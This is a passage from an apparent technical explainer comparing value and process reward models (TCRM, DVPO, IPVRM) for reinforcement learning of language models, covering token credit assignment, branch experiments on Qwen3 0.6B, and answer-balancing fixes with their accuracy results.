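The term v_{t−1} depends only on the prefix, so it cancels when the algorithm compares next tokens directly. The other term multiplies the change in the average by the token's position. An increase of 0.01 in v_t therefore adds 0.1 to the credit of the tenth token and 10 to the credit of the thousandth. Gao and colleagues normalize the advantages, but dividing a whole batch by one number doesn't remove this imbalance between early and late tokens.

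They also tested the advantages against actual outcomes. They stopped Qwen3 0.6B partway through its solutions, added each of the five most likely next tokens, and let the policy finish each version once. This is close to a direct test of the shortcut, because it compares different next tokens after the same prefix. Across 2,500 branches, the correlation between a token's advantage and final success was 0.0226, too small to distinguish from zero. The prefix value predicted success better, ranking a successful branch above a failed one 64 percent of the time, though some of that may reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

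The near-zero correlation is only weak evidence against IPVRM, because the policy finished each branch only once. If true token advantages had a standard deviation of 0.02 and the success rate were one third, even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.04. The result therefore does not show whether IPVRM gives credit to the right tokens.

### Frozen, conditioned or refreshed

When training raises the probability of 1 after A from 0.5 to 0.8 in the two-token example, A becomes the better first token. The three methods respond differently:

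| Method | What happens during reinforcement learning | Its value for A | Role in the policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCRM, frozen | Nothing changes | Stays at 0.5 | Baseline only |
| DVPO | Frozen weights, conditioned on samples from a policy | Rises only if the samples reveal the change | The entire advantage |
| IPVRM | Retrains on recent answers | Rises as new outcomes come in | Part of the advantage |

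A frozen model is safest where its value is only a baseline, as in the TCRM runs. DVPO lacks this protection, so if its estimate for A stayed at 0.5, it would keep pushing the policy toward B, even though B is now worth 0.2 less than A. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest occasionally updating the value model with new preference data. That data would help with new kinds of answers, but the value model would also need to learn how the current policy finishes them.

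Retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning keeps it up to date with the policy, but can also make it less accurate. When Gao and colleagues retrained IPVRM on each new batch without further precautions, its accuracy fell to near chance on Llama 3.2 1B, and the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model. This happened because easy problems produced almost only correct answers and hard ones almost only wrong answers.

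They fixed this in two ways. The first was to weight the answers so that correct and wrong answers to each problem have equal total weight. If three of four answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.25 and the wrong one gets 0.75. The second was to add the log-odds of the problem's success rate to the score inside the loss, so that the model has to learn only how a prefix differs from what is normal for that problem.

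That adjustment also removes a limitation of log-ratios. *From r to Q* shows that the log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's own text, equals minus a KL divergence, so the average can never be positive. But if the reference model solves a problem 90 percent of the time, the log-odds of success near the start of an answer should be about +2.2. The added term lets the score reach that value, which log-ratios alone can't do.

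With both fixes, the refreshed model beat the frozen one on Llama 3.2 1B. On Qwen3 0.6B with DistRL, balancing the updates improved accuracy more than the new loss did. Replacing the implicit process reward model with IPVRM raised accuracy from 14.7 to 15.4 percent, and balancing then raised it to 16.7 percent. The choice of reference model mattered about as much as balancing. Measuring log-ratios against the policy that generated the current batch gave 16.7 percent, while measuring them against the fixed model from before reinforcement learning gave 15.2 percent.
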